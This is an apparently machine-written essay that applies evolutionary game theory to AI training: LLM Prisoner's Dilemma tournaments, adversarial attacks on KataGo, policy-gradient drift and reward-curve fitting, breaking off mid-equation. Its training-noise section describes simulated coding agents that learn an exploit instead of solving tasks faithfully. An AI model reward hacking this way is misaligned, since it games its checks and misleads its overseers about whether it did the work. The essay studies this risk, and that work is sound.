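
Many behaviours, such as how much a trading program bids, vary by degree. Biologists study such behaviours with adaptive dynamics, which treats evolution as a series of small mutations that each either die out or take over a nearly uniform population. In this model, a strategy that no rival can invade may differ from the one that gradual change approaches.

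Suppose each firm in a market does best by spending 50% more on advertising than its rivals, so a firm that spends $y$ among rivals who spend $x$ earns $-(y-1.5x)^2$. If everyone spends nothing, spending nothing is the best reply, so no rival can invade and zero is an ESS. If everyone spends 10, a firm that moves up to 11 earns −16, compared with −25 for the rest, and one that cuts back to 9 earns −36. Spending therefore rises and never returns to zero, and the same happens from any starting level above zero, however small. The earlier rule that an ESS is a stable rest point does not cover this case because it relied on a finite list of strategies.

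The opposite can happen too. Suppose market stalls stand on a street that runs from −1 to 1, and a stall at $y$ facing a competitor at $x$ earns $-y^2+2(y-x)^2$. The first term reflects that most customers are near the middle, and the second that a stall gains by standing apart from its competitor. If all the stalls are at 0.5, one that moves to 0.4 earns −0.14 while the others earn −0.25, and one that moves to 0.6 earns −0.34. Small changes therefore bring all the stalls towards the middle. Once they are all at 0, though, a stall that moves slightly to either side earns more than those that stay. The population then splits in two, which biologists call evolutionary branching, until half the stalls are at each end of the street. Each stall there earns 3 on average, and one that returned to the middle would earn 2.

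A single policy that learned its position through small gradient steps in self-play would move to 0 and stop. Its training curve would be flat, but strategies on either side of 0 could still invade.

### Tit for Tat and neutral drift

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated play, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

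Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, so that matches last ten rounds on average. Two Tit for Tat players earn 30 each. A player who always defects takes 5 from Tit for Tat in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14. In a population of Tit for Tat players, then, a defector does badly. (The result depends on the chance that a match stops after each round. Above 50%, defection pays better.)

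A player who always cooperates earns 30 against Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat earns 30 against it, and two players who always cooperate earn 30 each. Both ESS conditions fail because all the payoffs are equal. Selection favours neither strategy, so their shares drift at random.

Drift between Tit for Tat and unconditional cooperation does not change anyone's payoff until a defector arrives. A defector earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator but 14 against Tit for Tat. If a share $a$ of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest plays Tit for Tat, a rare defector earns $14+36a$ on average. That exceeds the 30 the others earn once $a$ passes 16/36, or about 44%.

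I expect trained agents to have the same weakness. If self-play contains no defectors, the part of a policy that punishes defection does not affect the reward, and later updates can gradually remove it without changing the score. Someone has to defect against the policy to find out whether it still punishes defection.

### Tournaments among language models

Researchers have recently run evolutionary tournaments with language models as players. Selection in these tournaments changes which model or instruction is used, much as it would if people copied setups that worked for others. None of the experiments trains the models.

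Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. They had ChatGPT-4o turn the descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. They then simulated populations of 12 players, each with one attitude. At each step, a copy of one player replaced a random player, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. A run ended when all players had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would win with a probability equal to its starting share.

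Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per setting instead of 100. The table gives results for the plainest prompt, with payoffs per round.

| Model | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Runs ending aggressive, from 4 in 12 | Runs ending aggressive, from 8 in 12 |
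|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.81 | 1.55 | 14% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.56 | 1.41 | 4% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 2% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.23 | 1.24 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.99 | 2.40 | 14% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.02 | 1.07 | 2% | 22% |

Willis and colleagues point out that, for the two older models, the aggressive attitude is an ESS among the three. Neutral players also earn less against it. But leaving the neutral players aside, I calculate that cooperators do better than aggressive players once they make up more than about 22% of a large ChatGPT-4o population or 9% of a large Claude 3.5 Sonnet one. In the ChatGPT-4o runs that started with eight aggressive players, all three attitudes initially earned about 1.94 points per round, so it makes sense that aggression won about two thirds of the time, as chance would predict. With Claude 3.5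 Sonnet, the same starting mix favoured the cooperators.

Under this prompt, none of the four newer models produces aggressive strategies that resist cooperators, though the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is nearly a tie. The result reversed for both Gemini models when the prompt described a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation, with aggressive strategies doing better against aggression than cooperative ones did. Starting from eight aggressive players, 65% of the Flash runs and 60% of the Pro runs ended in aggression.

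However, a high figure doesn't always mean that aggression is stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggression won 59% of runs from that start, even though cooperators earned more against it (2.77 to 2.43). The payoffs were so close that chance probably explains much of this result.

Zúñiga Bolívar also ran matches in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping. From an even start, all 12 combinations of model and prompt then ended in aggression more often than without the flips. The reason may be, as Willis and colleagues had suggested, that an occasional deliberate defection is hard to distinguish from an accident. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that all the results for the newer models rest on a single set of 75 strategies for each combination, so a fresh set might behave differently. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, which makes coding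 ability hard to separate from strategic disposition.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models choose every move themselves. Most of their tournaments had 24 players, with two each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of the first four phases, strategies that scored above average gained players. They mainly varied the chance that a match would end after each round. At 75%, which favours defection, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2.2% of moves and grew from 2 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 95.7% of moves and was gone by the third phase. When the chance was 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 players to 3.

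At 25%, the populations in the tournament with these two models never changed, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as a stable equilibrium. I think that reads too much into the result. Their update rule rounds to whole players, so a strategy with two players gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Smaller advantages could have lasted through every phase without changing the populations. They also ran each of these conditions only once.

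Cooperation looks more fragile in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and an instruction to be either selfish or collective. Users tended to copy others who earned more, and small random changes kept reintroducing the alternatives. After 2,000 generations, the researchers measured how common the collective instruction was and how much of the possible benefit the group achieved.

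| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Benefit achieved, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Benefit achieved, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Part of the explanation is that contributors get less back in larger groups. In the first game, each contribution of 1 grows to 2, which the whole group shares equally, so a contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Retaliation is also harder, because players see how many others cooperated but not which ones, so they can't punish a defector without also punishing everyone else. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective players, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

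The paper presents its results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast, since real users have loyalties and switching costs that the simulation leaves out. Still, the cooperative results from two-player games don't carry over to large groups. A test against rivals should use groups of the size the agent will meet.

### Rivals that nobody has tried

The results of all these tests depend on which rivals are included. In self-play, the rivals are copies and earlier versions of the learner, which tend to share its weaknesses.

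The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) held KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not respond to the threat to the ring until it was too late. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

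KataGo's behaviour had lasted through an enormous amount of self-play, but that was little evidence of how it would hold up against unfamiliar kinds of opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding the attack to the training would fix the problem. They tried training on hand-made positions that contained the attack, and also repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other. They also tried replacing the usual kind of neural network with a different one. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

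If an agent's failures would be serious, it therefore makes sense to freeze its policy and train a new opponent against it, and to repeat this after every repair. Failing to find a weakness is good evidence only if the search was thorough, so a developer should report how much training the opponent received and what kinds of moves it could try.

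## Predict which of several stable behaviours a run will reach

Several behaviours can each withstand every rare rival, but a run will end at only one of them. The stag hunt is a simple example. Two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3. In a large population, hunting stag has the higher average payoff if more than 75% of the others do it, and hunting hare does if fewer do. "Everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are both strict equilibria, so both are stable.

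A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that state. The all-stag basin contains every population with more than 75% stag hunters. A population that starts at 70% ends up hunting hare, even though everyone would be better off hunting stag. The boundary depends on the payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two players get 3 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second and nothing if they differ. The first action has the higher expected payoff when a player expects the other to choose it more than 25% of the time, and players who began by expecting it 49% of the time settled on it at once.

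With three or more strategies, the basins also depend on the learning rule. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) compares the replicator equation with a rule under which learners move straight towards the current best reply. Both rules have the same equilibria, but Castro cites a family of three-strategy games, constructed by Golman and Page, in which almost every starting point that leads to a certain equilibrium under one rule leads elsewhere under the other. Castro proves that a stable equilibrium's basins under the two rules overlap substantially if there is also an unstable equilibrium that mixes all the strategies and the replicator path can't leave a certain region around the stable one. So to predict the outcome of a run, we need to know its starting point and learning rule as well as the stable behaviours.

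### When two strategies earn the same reward

Suppose the coding agent can repair a program by patching the existing code or by rewriting it, and both methods always earn 1.0. Even though the rewards are equal, under softmax policy gradient the method that the agent is initially more likely to use extends its lead, as noted earlier.

Barzdukas and colleagues proved this first, and Geodesic gives a shorter proof. Call the two best strategies $a$ and $b$, and their shared reward $r^*$. Each logit rises at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar{R})$, as derived earlier, and $\ln(p_a/p_b)$ is the difference between the two logits. Therefore

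$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (p_a-p_b)\,(r^*-\bar{R}).$$

The second factor is positive as long as the agent sometimes takes a worse action, and a softmax policy always gives worse actions some probability. If $a$ starts ahead, the first factor is positive too, so the lead grows. A growing lead can't fall to zero, so $a$ stays ahead and the ratio keeps rising.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the probability of $a$ eventually approaches 1. In this model it does, and their method supplies most of the proof. They track $v_i = e^{-\theta_i}$, where $\theta_i$ is the logit, and show that $v_b - v_a$ never changes when $a$ and $b$ earn the same reward. They also show that $v$ grows without limit for every inferior strategy, which means that its logit falls without limit. Because policy gradient changes the logits by amounts that add up to zero, at least one of the best logits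 must then rise without limit, and its $v$ must shrink to zero. Since $v_b$ always exceeds $v_a$ by the same amount, only $v_a$ can shrink to zero. The ratio $p_a/p_b$ equals $v_b/v_a$, so it grows without limit.

The same two facts give the exact mixture at each stage. In this example, the agent starts by failing 90% of the time, patching 6% and rewriting 4%.

| Failing | Patching | Rewriting | Patching divided by rewriting |
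|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 73% | 17% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 91% | 8% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 36 |

A developer could easily overlook a difference of two percentage points, but it leads to near-total reliance on patching. The process is slow because the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time.

Under the replicator equation or a natural gradient, equal rewards leave the ratio of patching to rewriting at 1.5, so the agent ends up patching 60% of the time and rewriting 40%. The choice of optimiser can therefore determine whether the less common method survives.

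Rad and colleagues find that under GRPO, if $J$ is positive, the kind of correct answer that starts out most common eventually replaces the others. A kind gains share among the correct answers when its share exceeds the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers are of the same kind. If 60% of correct answers use patching and 40% use rewriting, that chance is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so patching gains share and rewriting loses it. With a perfect grader and one kind of wrong answer, the losing kind's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt{t}$ under plain policy gradient. Wrong answers instead spread out evenly over their different kinds.

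These results again assume separate logits. In a real network, training on one method could also strengthen the other. Geodesic suggests testing the effect by giving models a harmless habit, such as calling bugs "goblins" in their reasoning, at various starting frequencies. If the theory carries over, reinforcement learning should make the habit more common in models that initially show it in most attempts and less common in the rest, even though the habit doesn't affect reward.

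### Chance in the attempts that training samples

If patching and rewriting start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them that way. But training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, which are rarely balanced between the two.

Geodesic simulated this with three actions, two of which earned the same high reward. Every run started from the same policy, with the two best actions equally likely, and each update compared an attempt with the others in its group. Some runs ended up relying mostly on one of the best actions, and some on the other. An action that happened to come up more often in the early groups became more likely, so it came up more often in later groups. The runs ended closer together with larger batches, a lower learning rate and more steps.

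Batch size affects how evenly an update reinforces two good methods. If the agent fails 90% of the time and uses each method 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 49% chance of containing more of one method than the other. Many of those groups contain a single success, so the update reinforces only that method. Among 800 attempts, each method appears about 40 times, and the counts typically differ by about nine.

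Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, the chance variation in which genes a finite population passes on. In their model, the random part of each update is proportional to the learning rate divided by the square root of the group size. A run at a quarter of the learning rate takes four times as many steps to cover the same distance, but each step has a sixteenth of the variance, so the total variance falls to a quarter and the spread between runs is roughly halved. Quadrupling the group size has about the same effect. Neither change preserves an even mix of two equally good strategies forever, because any small imbalance grows under policy gradient. Under the replicator equation, only drift moves the mix.

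Sampling can also change which behaviour a run reaches when the behaviours earn different rewards. Geodesic ran the same kind of simulation for the coding agent, which could solve tasks faithfully or use an exploit, with small groups and large steps. From some starting points, a run following the exact gradient was still solving tasks faithfully when training stopped, but a few of the sampled runs found the exploit early and learned it.

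One run that avoids the exploit is therefore weak evidence that the next run with the same settings will too. If a quarter of runs would end in the exploit, there is a 42% chance that three runs would all avoid it, and a 6% chance that ten would. Geodesic lists the spread of outcomes across real language-model runs as an open question. Repeating a large training run ten times is very expensive, but developers could repeat just the early part, where the simulations suggest most of the divergence begins.

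### Rare errors over a very long time

The ESS test considers a single small invasion with no further disturbances. If errors keep happening, enough of them will eventually coincide to push the population out of one basin and into another. Foster and Young introduced the idea of stochastic stability in 1990 to deal with this, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies it to populations of AI agents. It fixes the population size and the error rate, works out the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run, and only then lets the error rate shrink towards zero. The states that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are stochastically stable.

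In each round, every hunter in a group of 50 makes the choice that would have paid best against the whole group's last choices, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ a hunter does the opposite by mistake. Hunting stag pays best if at least 38 of the 50 hunted stag in the last round.

- If everyone is hunting stag, 13 errors in one round leave 37 stag hunters, and the rest then switch to hare.
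- If everyone is hunting hare, it takes 38 errors in one round to make stag worthwhile.

The chance of the 13 errors needed to leave all-stag is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{13}$, and the chance of the 38 errors needed to leave all-hare is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{38}$. Leaving all-hare is therefore less likely by a factor of roughly $\varepsilon^{25}$, which shrinks as errors become rarer. The share of time that the population spends hunting stag then approaches zero, so only all-hare is stochastically stable, even though it is the worse outcome.

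Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved a general version for symmetric two-player, two-strategy games with two strict equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. Their model selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* defines a strategy as risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy. Against such an opponent, hare has an expected payoff of 3 and stag has 2.

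Errors can also favour the better equilibrium. Kandori and colleagues show that they do when both strategies have the same worst-case payoff. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a player gets 0 from a mismatch whichever action they chose, so the outcome with a payoff of 3 lasts. Stag hunting doesn't last in the stag hunt because a stag hunter whose partner makes an error gets 0, while a hare hunter loses nothing.

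*Interactive Alignment* describes what this could mean for AI agents that people copy and modify. A cooperative type of agent might resist every small direct invasion, but a rare sequence of mutations could still move the population into the basin of attraction of a selfish type. The paper suggests that stochastic stability may describe the medium-run evolution of such populations better than the ESS test.

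The prediction depends on how the hunters learn. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* analyses a model in which players meet in random pairs and everyone then adopts whichever strategy had the higher average payoff. With the payoffs used here, two simultaneous errors can move the population out of all-hare. If the two hunters who try stag happen to meet, they get 4 each while everyone else gets 3, and the others copy them. Leaving all-stag takes 11 errors in a population of 50, so the prediction is now stag, even though the payoffs and the number of hunters are the same. With only four hunters, a single error can break up all-stag, and the prediction returns to hare. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* reports a similar dependence on population size for hunts that need three people.

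The definition of stochastic stability lets errors become vanishingly rare, but a real population has some fixed error rate. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* analyses a version of the random-pairs model in which one player revises at a time. If the error rate is low but fixed, a large enough population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant outcome, even though the better outcome is the stochastically stable one. Anyone applying the theory should therefore use the error rate they expect in their calculations.

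### Whether the wait is too long to matter

Stochastic stability describes behaviour in the very long run, which may be too far off to matter. For the 50 hunters who respond to the whole group, the average wait before 13 of them err in the same round is about 1,000 rounds if each hunter errs 10% of the time, and about 400 trillion if each errs 1% of the time. The wait also grows with group size. At a 5% error rate, it rises from about 1.3 million rounds for 50 hunters to over 200 billion for 102. Over any realistic period, a population with a wait that long stays in the basin where it started.

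The economist Glenn Ellison replied to this objection in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), pointing out that people often respond to only a few neighbours, in which case a change can spread from a small cluster. Suppose the 50 hunters stand in a ring and each hunts with the two neighbours on either side. A hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour would average 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each now has a hare-hunting neighbour and keeps hunting hare, and their outer neighbours switch in the next round. Hare then spreads by one hunter in each direction per round and fills the ring in about 24 rounds.

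| Error rate | Average wait if hunters respond to the whole group | Average wait for two adjacent errors in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 rounds | 3 rounds |
| 5% | 1.3 million rounds | 9 rounds |
| 1% | 400 trillion rounds | 200 rounds |

In the ring, a larger population doesn't lengthen the wait for the first cluster, because there are more places where one can form. The population remains extremely unlikely to return to stag, since a hunter switches back only if both neighbours are hunting it.

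Ellison's reply holds for populations with this kind of structure. It could apply to software agents that mostly deal with a few regular partners. But an agent that responds to statistics about a whole market is closer to the first model, and its starting point may affect its behaviour for as long as anyone uses it.

For most individual training runs, the starting probabilities and the first few hundred updates are probably a better guide than stochastic stability. Stochastic stability requires errors that never stop, but in the model of Rad and colleagues, the sampling noise fades as the policy concentrates on one strategy. Unless the developer keeps some exploration going, the policy may almost never try the alternative again.

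### When errors are frequent

Very frequent copying errors change what selection favours. Biologists study this with quasispecies theory, which the chemist Manfred Eigen began to develop in the 1970s. When copying is inaccurate, a successful genotype is always surrounded by a cloud of mutants, called a quasispecies. Selection favours the cloud with the highest average growth rate, which may not contain the fastest-growing individual.

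Suppose an organism of type A makes three copies of itself per generation and any mutation kills the copy. Type B makes only two copies, but half of its mutations are harmless. If a fraction $u$ of all copies carry a mutation, the numbers of surviving offspring are

$$A:\ 3(1-u), \qquad B:\ 2\left(1-\tfrac{u}{2}\right) = 2-u.$$

At a mutation rate of 20%, A leaves 2.4 offspring and B leaves 1.8. At 60%, A leaves 1.2 and B leaves 1.4. They leave equal numbers at 50%, and above that rate B, the slower type, wins. Biologists call this outcome "survival of the flattest" because, if we picture fitness as height on a landscape, A sits on a high, narrow peak and B on a lower plateau.

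Claus Wilke and colleagues tested it in 2001 with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. They evolved each of 40 ancestors twice, once at a low mutation rate and once at a rate four times higher. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the faster one always won at low rates but lost once the rate was high enough.

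Random moves during training can change which strategy a reinforcement learning agent settles on. In a standard textbook exercise by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, an agent has to walk past a cliff. The shortest path runs along the edge, but an agent that sometimes moves at random will occasionally fall off. A learning method that accounts for the falls caused by its own random moves settles on a longer path away from the edge. If the developer then turns the random moves off, the shorter path becomes better, and continued training would start to favour it.

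### Noisy gradient descent and flat minima

Many researchers have proposed a similar effect on a network's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply, and flat if they barely raise it. Mini-batch training estimates each step from a small sample of the data, so the parameters keep fluctuating. If the fluctuations have variance $\sigma^2$ in a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, they raise the average loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\sigma^2$. A flat minimum can therefore have a lower average loss than a sharp one that is slightly deeper.

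The step size affects which minima a run can settle in, even without noise. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the steps overshoot by more each time. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, plain gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is above 20.

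The comparison with biology is loose because the digital organisms compete side by side, whereas a training run has only one set of parameters and has to escape a sharp minimum before it can find a flat one. Still, there is good reason to think that noise and large steps push training towards flat regions. The claim that flat minima produce better behaviour on new data is more controversial.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima do better on new data, because a flat minimum needs less precise parameter values and so is a simpler solution. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues compared small and large batches on several networks. Large batches led to sharper minima and lower accuracy on new data, even though both did about equally well on the training data. In 2020, Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced a training method that looks for flat regions,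 and it improved accuracy on several image-recognition tasks.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness depends on how we write the network down. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give a product of 1, so the model behaves identically on every input. But the greatest curvature is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first but not at the second. Curvature affects which parameters a run reaches, but it can't by itself explain how the model behaves on new data.

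Later experiments have also weakened the case. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained an image classifier on the whole dataset at every step, which removes sampling noise. It matched ordinary training once they added a penalty on steep gradients and adjusted other settings. Noise therefore isn't essential, though flatness may still help. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues compared many modern networks, using measures of sharpness designed to avoid Dinh's objection. Sharpness was often a poor predictor of accuracy on new data, and in several cases the sharper networks did better under distribution shift.

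Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on labelled examples, so it is a weak basis for predictions about reinforcement learning. To test whether a behaviour depends on precise parameter values, a developer can add small random changes to the parameters and measure how often the behaviour survives. If it disappears easily, further noisy training is likely to disturb it. Survival is some evidence that the behaviour is stable under the same training. A change in the environment needs a separate test because it alters the inputs rather than the parameters.

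## Check whether training has really settled

A flat reward curve means only that the reward is changing too slowly to see, though developers often take it as a sign that a run has reached its stable behaviour. The learner may still be improving, it may be about to get worse, or its training signal may have disappeared. The longest test of how far improvement can continue in constant conditions comes from bacteria.

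### Twelve populations since 1988

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day, his team moves 1% of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 generations. The team also freezes a sample every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so later generations can compete against their ancestors. Relative fitness is the later population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's in such a contest. The experiment has now passed 80,000 generations, according to the review *Simulating the host niche*.

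In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two simple curves to the first 50,000 generations. With $t$ for the number of generations and $w$ for average fitness relative to the ancestor, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the curves as

$$w_{\text{hyperbola}} = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431}, \qquad w_{\text{power law}} = (1+0.00515\,t)^{0.0950}.$$

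Under the hyperbola, fitness can never exceed 1.70. Under the power law it rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The curves are hard to tell apart at generation 20,000. Yet when Wiser's team fitted both to only the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola underestimated the later gains and the power law predicted them accurately. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a model that produces the power law because beneficial mutations help fitter bacteria less, and because lineages with different beneficial mutations hinder each other's spread.

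Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 further contests with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1% on average, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the hyperbola. One population gained only 0.6% in the first half of that period, which was not distinguishable from zero in 39 repeated contests. An observer who stopped at generation 50,000 could reasonably have concluded that this population had settled, but it gained 4.1% in the second half.

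The fitness curve also showed no sign beforehand of the experiment's best-known event. The liquid contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations could use it. Then one of them evolved the ability, and its numbers grew severalfold. Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples and reported in 2008 that some later samples evolved the ability again, but the ancestor and samples from the first 15,000 generations never did. They concluded that earlier mutations had made the ability more likely to evolve.

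In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde dispute the importance of this history. They argue that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene, and that with another common strain, citrate users would probably have appeared quickly in all twelve flasks. If they are right, the long wait was due more to the choice of strain than to the difficulty of evolving citrate use. Either way, 30,000 generations without citrate use were poor evidence that it would never appear.

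In a 2017 study, Benjamin Good and colleagues followed the populations' genes over 60,000 generations. *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors*, which uses their data, describes genetic change as rapid and almost steady, even though fitness gains had slowed. Good's team also found separate lineages that coexisted for long periods in most of the populations, which suggests that frequency-dependent selection had developed in a very simple environment.

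*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* presents a recent theory of this kind of continuing change. The theory predicts that, after an early phase, a population's different functions improve at the same rate. The population is then still improving, but in a steady pattern. The paper reports that the experiment's genetic data are consistent with the theory.

The choice of measurement also matters. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, but the twelve populations ranked differently under the two measures at almost every time point. Fitness describes performance in competition, but *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone.

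### What the populations lost on other foods

After decades on glucose, the populations had lost some of their ability to grow on other foods. One possible cause is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help on glucose reduce growth on other foods. The other is mutation accumulation, in which mutations that make no difference on glucose gradually break functions the bacteria no longer use. Several of the populations evolved unusually high mutation rates, and they should have lost more if accumulation is the cause.

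*The problem of mediocre generalists* sets out the dispute over whether the losses came mainly from pleiotropy or from mutation accumulation. After 20,000 generations, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski found that the losses had come early and that the populations with high mutation rates had not lost more than the others, which pointed to pleiotropy. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the comparison after 50,000 generations with a different growth test and more nutrients. By then the populations with high mutation rates had lost more, so Leiby and Marx concluded that mutation accumulation was the main cause. They also found some general improvements in the use of other nutrients.

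The two explanations may fit different periods. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) attributes most of the early changes to side effects of selection (pleiotropy), which broadened the bacteria's abilities in some conditions and narrowed them in others. Losses from pleiotropy should slow as adaptation slows, whereas mutation accumulation can continue without slowing after fitness has levelled off. Training a network past its plateau might likewise erode abilities that the reward doesn't measure, although networks don't mutate and the comparison is only suggestive.

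*Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* reports that several populations came to need citrate to grow at their best on glucose. The citrate binds iron and helps the cells take it up, but they don't eat the citrate. The liquid they grew in always contained citrate, so fitness tests in that liquid could not have revealed the dependence.

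### Reward curves with a built-in ceiling

Researchers also fit curves to the reward of language models in training. In earlier work, some of the researchers behind *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) found that reward under GRPO roughly follows

$$R(t) = R_\infty\left(1-e^{-t/M^{0.3}}\right),$$

where $M$ is the size of the model and $R_\infty$ is the final reward. A model ten times larger takes about twice as long to cover the same fraction of the distance.

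Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a different curve. They write $C$ for the amount of computation, $R_0$ for the starting reward and $A$ for the ceiling, and fit

$$\frac{R-R_0}{A-R_0} = \frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

The run makes half of its total gain by the point $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is.

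These formulas can look alike over the middle of a run and still give very different estimates of how much training remains. Suppose a model has made 90% of its eventual gain. Under the exponential curve, it reaches 99% when its total training is twice what it has had so far. Under Khatri and colleagues' curve with $B=1$, the total must be 11 times as much. Both formulas also have a ceiling built in, as the hyperbola did for the bacteria, so a good fit does not show that the ceiling is real.

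A better test is to fit a curve to the early part of a run and use it to predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) closely matched the reward up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. This is good evidence that their method improves smoothly, though only over a doubling or tripling of the computation.

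They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. When they calculated the final layer of the same model at higher numerical precision, its estimated ceiling on the same problems rose from a 52% success rate to 61%. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings than others. A run can therefore be close to the limit of its method while the model could still learn much more with a different one.

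### Reward as a weight on a spring

Ghosh and colleagues explain their reward curves with a model from physics, the damped oscillator. Picture a weight on a spring, moving through a thick liquid. Let $e$ be the gap between the current reward and its resting value. Their equation is

$$m\,\ddot{e} + c\,\dot{e} + K e = \text{noise},$$

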